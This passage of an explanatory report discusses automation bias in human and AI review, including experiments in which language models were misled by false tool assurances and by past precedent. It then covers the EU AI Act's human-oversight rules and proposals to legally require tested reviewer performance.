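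Following precedent is often sensible, but the prompt told the models to apply the written rules, which had not changed. The experiment used only close calls, where a small influence can change the outcome. The risk is greatest for organizations that store past decisions and show them to the model for similar cases, because one careless approval by a reviewer could then lead to many more.

A tool's output can have a similar effect, especially when it is reassuring. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in code, with notes from an automated code analyzer. Some notes falsely said that a safety check was present, and others falsely said that one was missing. The false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because they made the models look for the check and find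 it. Missing a flaw after a false assurance resembles the omission errors people make when a system raises no alarm.

Telling the models to treat the notes as unverified claims seemed to help at first, but the result did not replicate. Adding a separate step to check the notes worked better. When one model first checked each note against the code and then saw which ones had failed, its accuracy when the notes gave false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, and its gain was not significant.

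A model can therefore add to human review, but using it to replace the second person is harder to justify. The model should be given the original material without the first verdict or any assurance that all is well, for the same reason that a human second reviewer should. It also needs testing with planted errors, which is easier than testing people because a model can review thousands of them in a day.

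### EU law on human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in education, credit scoring and public services. Under Article 14, companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions.

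These rules do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline last updated October 2026). An amending regulation, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, set these later dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

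Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found nothing in the law's history to explain why it singles out automation bias. They point out that Article 14 places the duty to address this bias only on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. The organization that uses the system controls workload, training and the consequences of overruling the AI. Article 26 requires that organization to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should interpret the two articles together, so that both parties share the duty.

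Awareness is also hard to enforce. A provider might only add a warning to the manual, which experiments suggest would do little on its own. A single bad decision rarely proves bias, so experts would need a record of many decisions, and in areas such as fair hiring they may disagree about which ones were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier add that providers may protect themselves by making reviewers too skeptical, which would harm the people whose correct decisions get overturned.

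Another gap is that providers can decide by their own assessment that some systems are not high-risk, for example if the AI is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias may make the human assessment less independent, but the exemption doesn't take this into account. Data protection law may cover some of these cases. The EU's top court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively, even when an employee formally makes the final choice.

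EDPS focuses on practice rather than legal interpretation. It rejects several common assumptions, including that reviewers have the authority to overrule a system and that explanations always improve oversight. It also calls for standard measures of how well human oversight works, without which oversight may become a formality.

### Requiring tested review performance by law

Such measures could become a legal duty. The test could be how many errors reviewers catch, rather than whether they are aware of automation bias, which is harder to check. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite a similar proposal that would require organizations to show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight. The argument for it is that an untested reviewer can make a bad system look safe. The AI Act already requires providers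 to document the AI's accuracy, and it makes little sense to leave the people who are supposed to correct it untested.

The most obvious objection to testing reviewers is the cost. Laux and Ruschemeier say that empirical testing of each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators will demand it for every high-risk system. Even if reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error on that 70% detection rate would be about 9 percentage points either way, and a small organization might not review enough outputs to hide 100 errors among them.

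Companies could also game the test by planting easy errors. A fixed pass mark would encourage this, and no single mark would suit both checking spelling and checking drug doses. If the law counted only missed errors, it would reward reviewers for rejecting sound outputs. Many decisions in court or in hiring have no agreed right answer, so there may be no clear errors to plant. Scoring individual reviewers could also make them scapegoats, which the EDPS warns against.

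Most of these objections apply to a badly designed requirement. Without setting a pass mark, the law could require organizations to report undercorrection and overcorrection for the whole arrangement, and how many errors of each type they planted. It could start with tasks that have checkable answers, and let small organizations rely on tests that the provider runs with reviewers like theirs. Cost would remain a problem, but a company that can't afford to test whether its reviewers catch errors has a weak basis for telling regulators that they do.
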